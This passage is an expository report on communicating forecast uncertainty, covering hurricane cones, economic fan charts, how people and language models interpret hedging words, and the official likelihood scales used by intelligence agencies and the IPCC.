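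Blake and colleagues also found that the May ranges had been missing their 70% target. They recommended widening these ranges, which were hardly wider than the August ones even though forecasters know much less in May. The ranges for 2005 and 2006 were only 3 storms wide, while the May range in NOAA (2010) was 9 wide and recent ones have been 6 to 8. Comparing Olson's count with NOAA's midpoints suggests that about 4 of 7 ranges were right before 2010 and 11 of 17 since then. This improvement is far too small to distinguish from luck.

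### A cone made from past errors

The National Hurricane Center sets the width of its forecast cone from its past errors, without judging how uncertain a particular storm is. For each lead time, it finds the distance that two-thirds of its forecast errors from the previous five years fall within, which is nearly the same calculation as conformal prediction. It draws a circle with that radius around the storm's predicted position, and the cone is the outline of all the circles. The center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2026) gives the rule and the radii. In the Atlantic in 2026, the radius was 25 nautical miles for a forecast 12 hours ahead, 95 for three days and 200 for five days.

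When the cone first appeared in 2002, each circle's radius was the average error over the previous ten years (National Hurricane Center, 2026). If errors are normally distributed and equally large in every direction, such a circle contains the storm's center about 54% of the time, but nobody had chosen that coverage level. The agency switched to the two-thirds rule in 2007.

As with conformal prediction, coverage in a new season depends on whether that season's errors resemble past ones. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that average Atlantic track errors in 2025 were below the previous five-year average at every lead time, with the largest difference, 14%, at four days. If all the errors had shrunk by 14%, a circle sized to contain two-thirds of storm centers would have contained about 77% of them, again assuming a normal distribution. The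 cone therefore tends to be a little too wide while forecasts are improving.

A bad year could reverse that. The center uses five years of errors because annual errors vary a great deal (National Hurricane Center, 2026). Errors can be larger in El Niño years, when more storms may move into the westerly winds farther north. The 2026 cone was up to 8% narrower than the 2025 cone, and that season had a very strong El Niño.

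A cone of fixed size also doesn't account for differences between storms. Cangialosi and colleagues found smaller track errors for storms that were already strong when the forecast was made. The circles therefore probably contain the center of a major hurricane more than two-thirds of the time, and the center of a weak storm less often. One method in Gneiting and Raftery's simulation has the same weakness, because it used the same range at every step.

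One alternative is to run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and base the circle's size on the spread of the results, so that it can grow when the storm is hard to predict. But *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, found that circles from the main US system of this kind, meant to contain 70% of Atlantic storm positions, contained only 55% to 68%. An AI weather model did much better on the continuous ranked probability score, but its circles also fell short of 70% at every lead time but one. A model's spread can show which forecasts are more uncertain and still understate the uncertainty of all of them. The obvious remedy is to use past errors to set the overall size of the circles and the spread to vary them from forecast to forecast.

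In 2026 the hurricane center began testing a cone made of ellipses, with one axis for storms that move faster or slower than predicted and another for storms that veer left or right. It bases each axis on the 90th percentile of that kind of error, and says the storm's center should fall within each ellipse 90% of the time. If the axes are simply those two percentiles, the true figure must be lower, because the ellipse excludes the 10% of storms that veer too far and also those that stay close to the predicted line but move much too fast or slowly. With independent normal errors, the ellipse would hold only about 74% of storm centers, and each axis would have to be about 30% longer to reach 90%. The hurricane center may already make such an adjustment, and comparing the ellipses with a season's storms would show whether it does.

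### When readers mistake what the range is about

People just outside the cone may be in considerable danger. The cone shows where the center of the storm may go, but dangerous wind, rain and flooding can extend far from the center. The center itself also often leaves the cone. An earlier version of the official definition, still found in Hurricane Watch Net's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, put the chance that a storm's whole five-day path would stay inside at roughly 60% to 70%.

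People who mistake the cone for the danger zone are misled more as forecasts improve, because the cone shrinks with the forecasters' errors even though the storms don't get smaller. In 2013 the three-day circle in the Atlantic had a radius of 128 nautical miles, according to *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network* (2025). The 2026 circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles and covers 45% less area.

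Henson (2022) recounts that forecasters thought the cone, which replaced a single line on the map, would remind people that a hurricane affects a broad area. It had the opposite effect, and he calls it in some ways "a victim of its own success". According to Baker (2024), in *National Hurricane Center upgrades its 'cone of uncertainty' hurricane graphic*, a University of Miami study later suggested that a redesign could reduce the confusion, and the hurricane center began testing one about two years afterwards.

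The new graphic, which became official in 2026, adds storm watches and warnings for inland areas as well as the coast. The center reports strong support from users and says social science research favored the addition. That is encouraging, but people can like a map and still misread it. The redesign does at least address the right problem, because telling people that each circle holds two-thirds of past errors won't help them if they think the cone shows where the wind will blow.

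### Ranges for the economy

In February 2026, CBO (2026) gave "roughly a two-thirds chance" that the US economy would grow by between 0.5% and 3.9% that year. If that range is the middle two-thirds of a normal distribution, the chance of a contraction is about 10%, even though the range excludes zero. On the same assumption, a 90% range would run from about −0.7% to 5.1%.

Economic ranges are also harder to check than storm tracks because they often depend on assumptions about policy. CBO aims for the middle of the likely outcomes under current law (CBO, 2026). If Congress then passes a large tax cut and growth lands outside the range, it is hard to say how much of the miss to count against the forecast. CBO (2025) reviews its economic forecasts from as early as 1976 and compares them with those of the administration and private forecasters. But even 50 annual outcomes would be too few to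 reliably distinguish a true coverage rate of two-thirds from one of 60%.

The Bank of England has moved away from ranges with a fixed coverage level. Its fan charts showed the most likely path for inflation or growth, surrounded by bands that became paler toward the edges. The whole fan was meant to contain the outcome 90 times in 100, and the committee that sets interest rates used its judgment in drawing it. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting after several years of severe economic shocks. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) recommended eliminating the charts.

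MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* quotes his two reasons, that the charts "have weak conceptual foundations" and "receive little attention from the public". He wanted the Bank to convey uncertainty more qualitatively and to publish scenarios showing what would happen if, for example, energy prices rose sharply. According to City AM's *Bank of England commits to 'once in a generation' reform*, he argued that scenarios would tell the public more about why the Bank made its decisions and how well its plans would work if conditions changed.

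The Bank drew its fan charts around forecasts that assumed interest rates would stay constant or follow the path that financial markets expected. But the Bank sets those rates, and it will change them if inflation starts to drift. The charts therefore gave probabilities for a future that the Bank might not intend to allow, so the actual outcome was a poor test of them.

The Bank of England accepted all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations and said it would phase in the main reforms. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, later described the move away from fan charts as the biggest change, according to Today in the Markets. Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026) discusses the scenarios the Bank used in its April 2026 report, when war in Iran threatened both higher inflation and weaker growth. The Bank has also started to examine its mistakes more openly.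 Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) responds to Bernanke's recommendation that staff point out and explain significant forecast errors.

There is still a good case for publishing the probabilities somewhere. Without them, an evaluation can show that inflation was 3 points above the forecast, but not whether the Bank was as unsure as it should have been. Few members of the public may look at a fan chart, which is a reason to take it off the front page but keep its numbers in an appendix. The problem with the interest rate assumption is more serious. The Bank could solve it by giving probabilities that allow for its own likely decisions, though that would reveal more about those decisions than central banks usually like.

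### What an AI could borrow

The hurricane center can base its cone on past errors because it answers the same question repeatedly. It issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, fewer than usual, so five years of forecasts give it more than a thousand errors at the shorter lead times. Successive forecasts for one storm tend to have similar errors, so they provide less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. A chatbot might be asked about Montreal's population and then the cost of a new kitchen, and it has no comparable record of past errors for either question.

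Its developer could build one for some kinds of question. For Montreal, it could ask the model to forecast the populations of several hundred cities two years ahead, wait for the official figures, and use the margin of error that covers two-thirds of the forecasts. Using old questions would be quicker, but the model may have seen the answers in training, which would make the errors look too small. The developer would also have to decide which cities count as similar. A city whose growth depends on a recent change in immigration policy may not resemble the others, just as NOAA warned that a record-breaking El Niño might have effects nobody had seen before.

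For everything else, the seasonal outlook is a better model than the cone. NOAA fixes the level first, lets its forecasters judge how wide each range has to be, and explains in plain language what a "likely" range means. A developer could announce that any range its chatbot gives without a stated level should contain the truth 70% of the time. The developer could set that level without an error history, but would need one to check whether the ranges meet it. Meeting it might not require much wider ranges, since the unlabelled ranges in QuantSightBench came close to 70% coverage.

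Checking the promise would be much quicker for a chatbot than for hurricane forecasts. A chatbot can make 136 forecasts in an afternoon, and if they concern next week's prices or football scores, the outcomes will be known within days. The developer would have to choose the questions in advance, report the results by subject and repeat the test for each new model. The hurricane center can keep using errors from five years ago because its methods change gradually, but a chatbot's old errors may not apply once the developer has replaced the whole model.

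## What hedging words mean to people and to language models

NOAA's outlook gives "likely" ranges and defines "likely" as a 70% chance. Chatbots seldom define the word when they use it, so their readers have to supply their own number. Psychologists have been asking people for such numbers since at least 1967. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compared 20 studies covering 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the average answer varied only modestly between studies.

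The averages below come from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compiled 115 expressions from several older studies. The last column gives the range of the middle half of people's answers in a separate set of responses, from the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*.

| Expression | Average | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 90–98% |
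| Very likely | 85% | 80–95% |
| Probable | 68% | 60–75% |
| Likely | 66% | 65–75% |
| Better than even | 58% | 55–60% |
| Very unlikely | 12% | 5–10% |

For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the last column shows the answers for "highly likely" and "highly unlikely". The averages are rough because Duan and colleagues combined studies that asked for percentages with one that used a seven-point scale. This may explain why "absolutely certain" averaged 92%, below "certain" at 96%.

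Mosteller and Youtz also found that, as a simple rule, adding a modifier such as "very" halves a word's distance to the end of the scale. "Likely" is 34 points short of 100%, so "very likely" should be 17 points short, or 83%, close to the 85% in the table. The rule also works for negatives if we halve the distance of "likely" from 100% and count up from zero. That gives 17% for "unlikely", compared with an average of 20% in Duan and colleagues' list.

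Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* that positive words such as "likely" are generally closer to 50% than their negatives, such as "unlikely". This gives a writer some room to mislead. Someone told that an operation is "likely" to succeed will put the chance of success at about 66%, but someone told that it is "unlikely" to fail will put the chance of success at about 80%.

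Averages also hide how much people differ. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 studies, each of between 11 and 683 people. For 29 of the 35 expressions they analyzed, estimates varied between studies by clearly more than chance would explain. They also cite research in which individual estimates for "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most people are fairly consistent in their own usage, but one person may regularly use "likely" for anything above 50% and another for anything above 75%.

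Knowing where readers come from wouldn't help much to predict how they interpret a hedging word. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants and 150,000 judgments. Americans' estimates were only about 1.03 times as high as those of British participants, a difference far smaller than the disagreement between individuals. More than half of the estimates were multiples of 10, and one participant in five rounded every answer, so we shouldn't read much into a difference of two or three points between words.

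### Why "possible" has no stable meaning

Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as the exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes two clusters of answers in the earlier research, one near zero and one near 50%. Both readings are reasonable. An event with a 1% chance is possible in the sense that nobody can rule it out, but people also commonly say "it's possible" to mean "maybe".

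When people interpret a hedging word in two distinct ways, the average of their answers may not match anyone's interpretation. If three people in ten take the word to mean 5% and the other seven take it to mean 50%, the average is about 37%, which is the figure Petridis and colleagues cite from Mosteller and Youtz. Other collections of studies give 42% and 46%, perhaps because they include a different mix of the two kinds of reader. Adding a word doesn't necessarily make the meaning clearer. "Realistic possibility" had the most varied answers of any phrase in Kucharski's quiz, although British intelligence analysts have an official definition for it.

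*Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (Hashim, 2024) includes "possible" among five terms that people interpret consistently enough to use with patients. People agree that "possible" falls between "unlikely" and "likely". But patients may need to know whether the chance of a "possible" side effect is 5% or 50%, and they can't learn that from the ranking.

### The numbers that models give for words

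Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models from six companies to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They repeated each question ten times. In a second condition, the models also had to give a short reason.

On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do, and they gave almost exactly the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other words, their numbers were somewhat higher than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. That gap shrinks from 14 points to 5 if the models are instead compared with the 46% in Duan and colleagues' list.

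The models' numbers were more symmetrical than people's. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. A model may therefore treat "success is likely" and "failure is unlikely" as nearly equivalent when its readers don't. The paper's abstract also reports an upward bias for negative words in particular, but the evidence is thin. The extra bias averaged only 2 points and was on the edge of statistical significance, and the paper calls it "suggestive rather than established".

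Asking for a reason usually made a model's answers more consistent, but it occasionally led small models to give badly wrong answers. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5.4, sometimes gave "impossible" a 50% chance and once gave it 90%. Another small model gave "almost certain" a 1% chance because it was judging how likely anyone was to type the question. For "possible", several larger models became less consistent when asked for a reason. They may have been switching between the word's two meanings, although the researchers didn't test whether the answers formed two clusters.

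Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model is consistent when it converts between numbers and words. They gave it a number, asked for a word that describes it, and later asked what number the word represents. If a model turns 30 into "unlikely" and then turns "unlikely" into 20, the error is 10 points. Each model did this 150 times.

| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
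| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |

The last two models did worse than they would have by always answering 50, which would give an average error of about 25 points. The best results are about as good as ordinary vocabulary allows. Even a perfectly consistent speaker with k evenly spaced words would have an average error of 25/k points, because each word covers a band 100/k points wide. GPT-5.5's average error of 4.5 points is what such a speaker would achieve with five or six words.

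### Choosing a word for a known probability

A model may have to describe a number that another system has calculated, such as a patient's risk of cancer. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this task. Each prompt contained 100 probabilities scattered around a central value, as if a forecasting system had produced them. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was.

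The main score, from 0 to 1, reflects how often a model's phrases put two predictions in the right order, with a deduction for phrases it never uses. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. The next best model scored 0.78, and most of the others did much worse. GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time it saw the same numbers, and its phrases were within 8 points of the values in expert scales on average. It also gave similar answers whether the subject was cancer, floods or restaurants. The subject changed many of the other models' answers, but not in any consistent direction.

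GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 for the certainty of the prediction, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Supplying the exact parameters didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble putting this kind of uncertainty into words.

The test may be too harsh here. The probabilities had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points in the least certain predictions and under 2 in the most certain. A sensible person might describe none of them as "completely uncertain", yet a model loses points for never using that phrase. A model that ordered every prediction correctly with only two of the seven phrases would score at most 0.36 or 0.53, depending on which version of the deduction applies. When the researchers scored the answers against the variance of the predictions instead, GPT-5.4's score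 rose to 0.57, but it still made less use of the information than it did for likelihood.

### How often the model is right when it uses a word

The probability a model gives when asked what "likely" means is a definition of the word, and it doesn't show how often the model's "likely" statements are true. A model could define "likely" as 70% and still be right only half the time when it uses the word. It might be overconfident, or it might use "likely" for things it considers only 50% probable. Finding out how often it is right requires checking a record of its answers, and only some measure of its internal confidence can help tell the two explanations apart.

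Petridis and colleagues blur this distinction when they warn that people will underestimate the probability a model is expressing, because models assign higher probabilities to hedging words than people do. That follows only if models also choose their hedges by those definitions, which the experiment didn't test.

Duan and colleagues work from the record instead. Their method, called VOCAL, has three steps:

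1. Ask a model questions with known answers, using a prompt that lists hedges and tells the model to work some into its reply.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong and note which hedges it contains.
3. Find a value between 0 and 1 for each hedge so that the values best predict which answers are right.

If an answer contains several hedges, VOCAL takes the average of their values as the answer's confidence. It then adds up −ln(confidence) for every right answer and −ln(1 − confidence) for every wrong one, and looks for the values that make the total as small as possible. This is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. For a hedge that always appears alone, in n answers of which r are right, the total is

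−r ln c − (n − r) ln(1 − c),

which is smallest when c = r/n. The best value is simply the share of right answers.

Combinations of hedges complicate matters. Suppose a model gives these 30 answers.

| Hedges in the answer | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely" only | 10 | 6 |
| "Almost certain" only | 10 | 9 |
| Both | 10 | 5 |

From the first two rows, VOCAL would learn 60% for "likely" and 90% for "almost certain". Those values predict that 75% of the answers with both hedges will be right, but only half are. Fitting all three rows lowers "likely" to about 50% and "almost certain" to about 85%. Neither value now matches how often answers with only that hedge are right.

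Many hedges are too rare to estimate separately, so VOCAL also adds a small penalty when similar phrases get different values. It measures similarity by how many short sequences of characters, apparently three characters long, two phrases share. By that measure "likely" is closer to "unlikely" (4 of 6 sequences in common) than to "very likely" (4 of 9), so the penalty slightly pulls the values of some words toward those of their opposites.

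### What VOCAL achieves

Duan and colleagues mostly judged VOCAL by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they used people's average values for the hedges, OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 0.41 on a set of school mathematics problems, so its more confident answers were more likely to be wrong. With VOCAL's values, the score rose to about 0.6. VOCAL had the best score in five of six comparisons with other methods that need only one answer per question, and it often came close to methods that need five. For GPT-4o on science questions, VOCAL scored 0.70 and the best other single-answer method scored 0.66.

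Hedges therefore carry some information about which answers to trust, and interpreting them with a model's own record can recover more of it than using a table of human meanings. The values also transferred fairly well between models. Those learned from one model and applied to another scored between 0.60 and 0.72 on the science questions.

This measure only assesses how answers are ranked. Halving every hedge's value would leave the score unchanged, so a good score doesn't mean that "likely" answers are right as often as VOCAL's value implies. Duan and colleagues also checked calibration, but they first stretched each method's values to run from 0 to 1, which changed the probabilities being tested. After a further correction fitted to the outcomes, VOCAL's average calibration error was only about 3 percentage points, the lowest of the seven methods. That is a good result for the corrected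 values, but it doesn't validate the original value for each hedge.

Some of the fitted values can't be used as probabilities. For GPT-4o on the science questions, "very likely" got 0.355 and "likely" got 0.000. Taken literally, the zero means that an answer hedged only with "likely" is certain to be wrong. More plausibly, the researchers stretched these values too. Every number in the GPT-4o list is a multiple of 1/31, as would happen if the original values had covered a narrow band in 31 small steps. The zero would then mean only that "likely" ranked lowest in the list. Duan and colleagues treat the gap between GPT-4o's 0.355 for "very likely" and people's 0.853 as a difference in meaning, but the figures can't support that conclusion.

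The values also vary widely between subjects. For the older GPT-3.5, the fitted value for "not completely confident" was 0.003 on medical questions and 0.760 on science questions. The model may have been much less reliable on one subject when it used that phrase, but the phrase may also have appeared in only a handful of answers. Duan and colleagues used 300 training questions from each test. They chart how often the models used various hedges, but their tables of fitted values don't give the number of answers behind each value. If a model is right in 6 of 10 "likely" answers, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 26% to 88%. Estimating that accuracy to within 5 percentage points would take about 370 such answers.

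A developer with that many answers could publish a useful table showing, for example, that the model's "likely" answers to medical questions are right 58% of the time. As with ranges widened by conformal prediction, the probability would come from whoever kept the record, and the model need not have meant 58% by "likely". The rate could also depend on the prompt. VOCAL's prompt tells the model to use hedges, and answers that a chatbot hedges without being told to might be right at a different rate.

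### Hedges in context and in other languages

Models interpret people's hedges as well as produce their own. Petridis and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Catarina Belém and colleagues that examined how models turn a speaker's hedge into a number. The models gave the same hedge a higher number when they believed the speaker's statement was true than when they believed it was false. People did this too, but much less. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarize a report that calls a delay "unlikely". If the model believes delays are common, it may overstate the probability the report's author had in mind.

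In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) studied how readers of seven languages interpret AI hedges. They had GPT-5 mini write answers with different degrees of confidence, then showed 80 answers in each language to native speakers. Each person gave a lower and an upper limit for how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was to be correct. The limits were on average 22 to 29 points apart, depending on the language, so even a single reader usually took a phrase to cover a fairly wide range.

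Italian and Hindi speakers gave weak hedges higher numbers than speakers of most other languages, while Japanese speakers gave strong phrases lower ones. Some of these differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers, because GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language. Its weak Italian hedges could have been stronger than its weak German ones. Each language also had only seven to ten readers. The researchers dropped six of the original 70 readers because they gave a strong phrase a lower limit under 40% or a weak one an upper limit above 60%. Some of the six were probably careless, but others may have understood the phrases differently, which is what the study set out to measure.

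Terranova and colleagues then tested 23 versions of openly available models on multiple-choice questions, translating each hedge into probabilities with the help of the readers' answers. The models were best calibrated in English, although the difference from French wasn't significant. Hedges were better calibrated than the percentages the same models stated, and both were worse than the probabilities the models assigned internally to the answer options. Some models expressed less than 25% confidence in their chosen answer to a question with only four options, when a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. Replacing words with percentages removes the disagreement between readers, but the model can still state the wrong percentage. (The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, so leading models may do better.)

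### How far people rely on confident wording

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how people act on an AI's hedges rather than what number they assign to them. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages and gave them difficult geography questions in that language and in English. After each question, participants saw only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. They couldn't see the AI's answer, so they had to decide almost entirely from the wording.

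The researchers separately had GPT-4o and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer thousands of exam questions using phrases that expressed different levels of confidence. The table shows how often people relied on strongly worded replies, such as "I am 100% sure it is", and how often each model was wrong when it used such wording.

| Language | People relied on the reply | GPT-4o was wrong | Llama 3.1 8B was wrong |
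|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 38% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 63% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 77% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 70% |

Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate the risk that someone will rely on a strongly worded wrong answer. For English speakers using GPT-4o, that is 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7%. For Japanese speakers using the Llama model, it is 55%. The calculation combines geography questions with exam questions, and it assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. In real use, they would see the whole answer and might notice a mistake.

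A high figure also doesn't always mean that people trust the model too much. If GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers are right 89% of the time, relying on them is sensible for a pub quiz, though not for a drug dose. Llama's results are much more worrying. More than three quarters of its strongly worded German answers were wrong. Its accuracy was about the same whether it sounded sure or unsure, so people would have gained almost nothing by relying less on its hedged answers.

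Hedging more often doesn't necessarily make people more careful. GPT-4o used a weak phrase in 59% of its Japanese answers, much more often than in English, which matches how Japanese speakers tend to write and talk. But the bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. They may have treated some Japanese hedges as politeness. A developer who applied an English hedging policy unchanged in Japanese would therefore misjudge its effect on users.

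People relied even more on plain replies, such as "The answer is...", than on replies that stressed how sure the AI was. This matters because earlier work cited by Rathi and colleagues found that models seldom express their confidence unless asked. A 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, summarized by Petridis and colleagues, found that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers, whether or not the answers were more accurate.

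## Intelligence and climate bodies that fix the meaning of words

An organization whose readers disagree about what "likely" means can publish a word scale, a table that assigns each hedge a probability or a range of probabilities. American and British intelligence agencies have such scales, and so does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The idea goes back to a misunderstanding in 1951, which Sherman Kent of the CIA's Office of National Estimates later recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

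That March, Kent's office told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65% in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from about 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the wording but not on how likely an attack was, and the office had already issued 28 other estimates that might have the same fault.

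Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, came up with two remedies. They reserved "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers such as "serious" and "distinct" before it. For everything else, they drew up a table of odds. They first attached numbers to 11 expressions, but analysts' evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. In the second version, they started with the numbers and used only five grades. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12.

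Even Kent didn't follow the table exactly. It gives 30% for "probably not" and its synonyms, which include "unlikely", but his note to readers says "unlikely" means about 25%. He also had to deal with stacked hedges such as "we believe it likely". Multiplying 75% by 75% would give 56%, which the writer almost never intends, so Kent let "likely" set the odds and ignored "we believe". (VOCAL averages stacked hedges instead.)

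Kent's colleagues mostly ignored or resisted the table, and he gave up on printing it in every estimate. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, looked for 50 expressions in the main findings of US estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. The most common by far was "will", which expresses no doubt and appeared more than 700 times.

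### The scales now in force

The United States adopted an official scale of likelihood terms after serious intelligence failures. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs contained statements of confidence that it didn't explain. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty. The current scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It has seven bands, and analysts who express a likelihood must use its terms. Two later amendments to the directive don't mention the scale. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* indicates that the directive was still in force in April 2026.

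*Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (UK government, 2025; unrevised as of June 2026) sets out the "probability yardstick" that British analysts use. The IPCC's scale comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). In *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of later IPCC reports, Janzwood notes that the framework hadn't changed since 2010, despite criticism that authors had applied it inconsistently.

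The table compares the three scales with Kent's. The IPCC's term for an even chance is "about as likely as not".

| Expression | Kent's proposal | US | UK | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95% to under 100% | not on the scale |
| Very likely or highly likely | 87–99% | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
| Even chance | 40–60% | 45–55% | no term | 33–66% |
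| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely or highly unlikely | not on the scale | 5–20% | 10–20% | 0–10% |

Suppose an American intelligence analyst, a British intelligence analyst and an IPCC author all believe that an event has a 40% chance. The American calls it "unlikely", the British analyst calls it a "realistic possibility", and the IPCC author calls it "about as likely as not". If the chance is 85%, both intelligence analysts can write "very likely" or "highly likely", while the IPCC author can only write "likely". A reader who learned the words from one scale will misread reports that use another. If a language model is trained on all of these reports, its training data contains the same words with several official meanings.

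Bands can also change over time. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* reproduces an earlier British scale in which "unlikely" meant 15–20% and "realistic possibility" meant 25–50%. "Unlikely" now means 25–35%, and "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%. The old and new ranges for "unlikely" don't overlap, so anyone checking British forecasts against outcomes has to know which scale applied when the analyst wrote them.

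### Gaps, shared edges and nested bands

The British scale leaves gaps between its bands, such as the one from 75% to 80%. The gaps cover about 30 of the 100 percentage points, although all the band limits are approximate. They rarely matter to an analyst who estimates in multiples of five, because every multiple from 5% to 95% except 50% falls in exactly one band. An analyst who thinks the chances are even has to lean one way or use words that aren't on the scale.

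The American bands leave no gaps between 1% and 99%, but they share endpoints, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". An analyst who moves from 54% to 56% also has to replace "roughly even chance" with "likely", which a reader may mistake for a substantial change of mind.

The IPCC's bands are nested. "Likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, so anything "very likely" or "virtually certain" (99–100%) is also "likely". The IPCC has in effect adopted the threshold theory of such words. If 95 out of 100 "likely" statements come true, IPCC authors have used the word as they define it, but American analysts have been too cautious, because their "likely" stops at 80%.

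In practice, readers can reasonably infer more. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to choose the language that conveys the most information, so an author who writes only "likely" presumably couldn't support "very likely". On that reading, "likely" means roughly 66–90%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues point out in *Verbal probabilities* that it's unclear to readers which of the two meanings the IPCC intends, and that the official one isn't intuitive. The IPCC could make the meaning clear by publishing separate bands, but then authors who knew only that a probability was above 66% would have no word for it.

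### When "likely" describes a range

The IPCC also applies its likelihood terms to ranges for quantities such as future warming. A "likely" range has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, and a "very likely" range at least a 90% chance. These figures are minimums, whereas NOAA's 70% is a target.

Because "likely" sets only a minimum probability of 66%, a record of outcomes can show that "likely" ranges are too narrow but not that they are too wide. Suppose a report gives such ranges for 100 independent quantities. If only 55 contain the true value, that is evidence that the ranges are too narrow, because if each had a 66% chance of containing it, 55 or fewer would do so less than 2% of the time. If 98 contain it, the ranges still meet the definition, even though a reader who prepared for a surprise one time in three prepared too much.

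The interval score doesn't fit a minimum probability very well either. An author may call a range "likely" when it has a 90% chance of containing the true value, but should expect a worse score at the 66% level than one who aims for exactly 66%.

The definition of "likely" would let authors attach the word to a range of almost any width. Mastrandrea and colleagues discourage this by warning against findings so general that they "lose substantive meaning" and preferring a full probability distribution when there is enough information for one. They also ask authors to report the probability of values outside the range where appropriate, which can matter more than the range itself. Someone building a sea wall, for example, needs to know whether a "likely" range for sea level leaves a 30% chance that the water will rise above it or almost none.

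### Likelihood and confidence

All three bodies separate how probable something is from how good the evidence is. For example, according to the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, which the blog martinhedberg.se appears to reproduce, we can have high confidence that two rolls of a die are extremely unlikely to both be sixes (a chance of about 3%), and equally high confidence that a tossed coin is about as likely as not to land heads.

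Yet the same text also gave confidence levels numbers. "Very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, which is hard to tell apart from "very likely". The report's physical science group mostly used likelihood, while its impacts group combined likelihood and confidence, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010). The 2010 guidance removed the numbers from the confidence scale. Confidence now runs from "very low" to "very high", depending on the evidence and how well it agrees, and Mastrandrea and colleagues say that readers shouldn't interpret it as a probability.

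This is clearer, but it limits what can be checked against outcomes. Under the guidance, authors who can't support a likelihood for a range should assign only a level of confidence. Like a range with no stated level, "medium confidence" doesn't specify how often such statements should prove true. The findings with the weakest basis are therefore often the hardest to hold anyone to.

The British confidence ratings are "high", "moderate" and "low". They reflect the information behind a judgment, the rigor of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the situation is. The UK government says they can also explain how susceptible a judgment is to change, which could be tested. If they do, low-confidence probabilities should move further than high-confidence ones as new information arrives. In this respect, the ratings are much like the "resilience" of an estimate.

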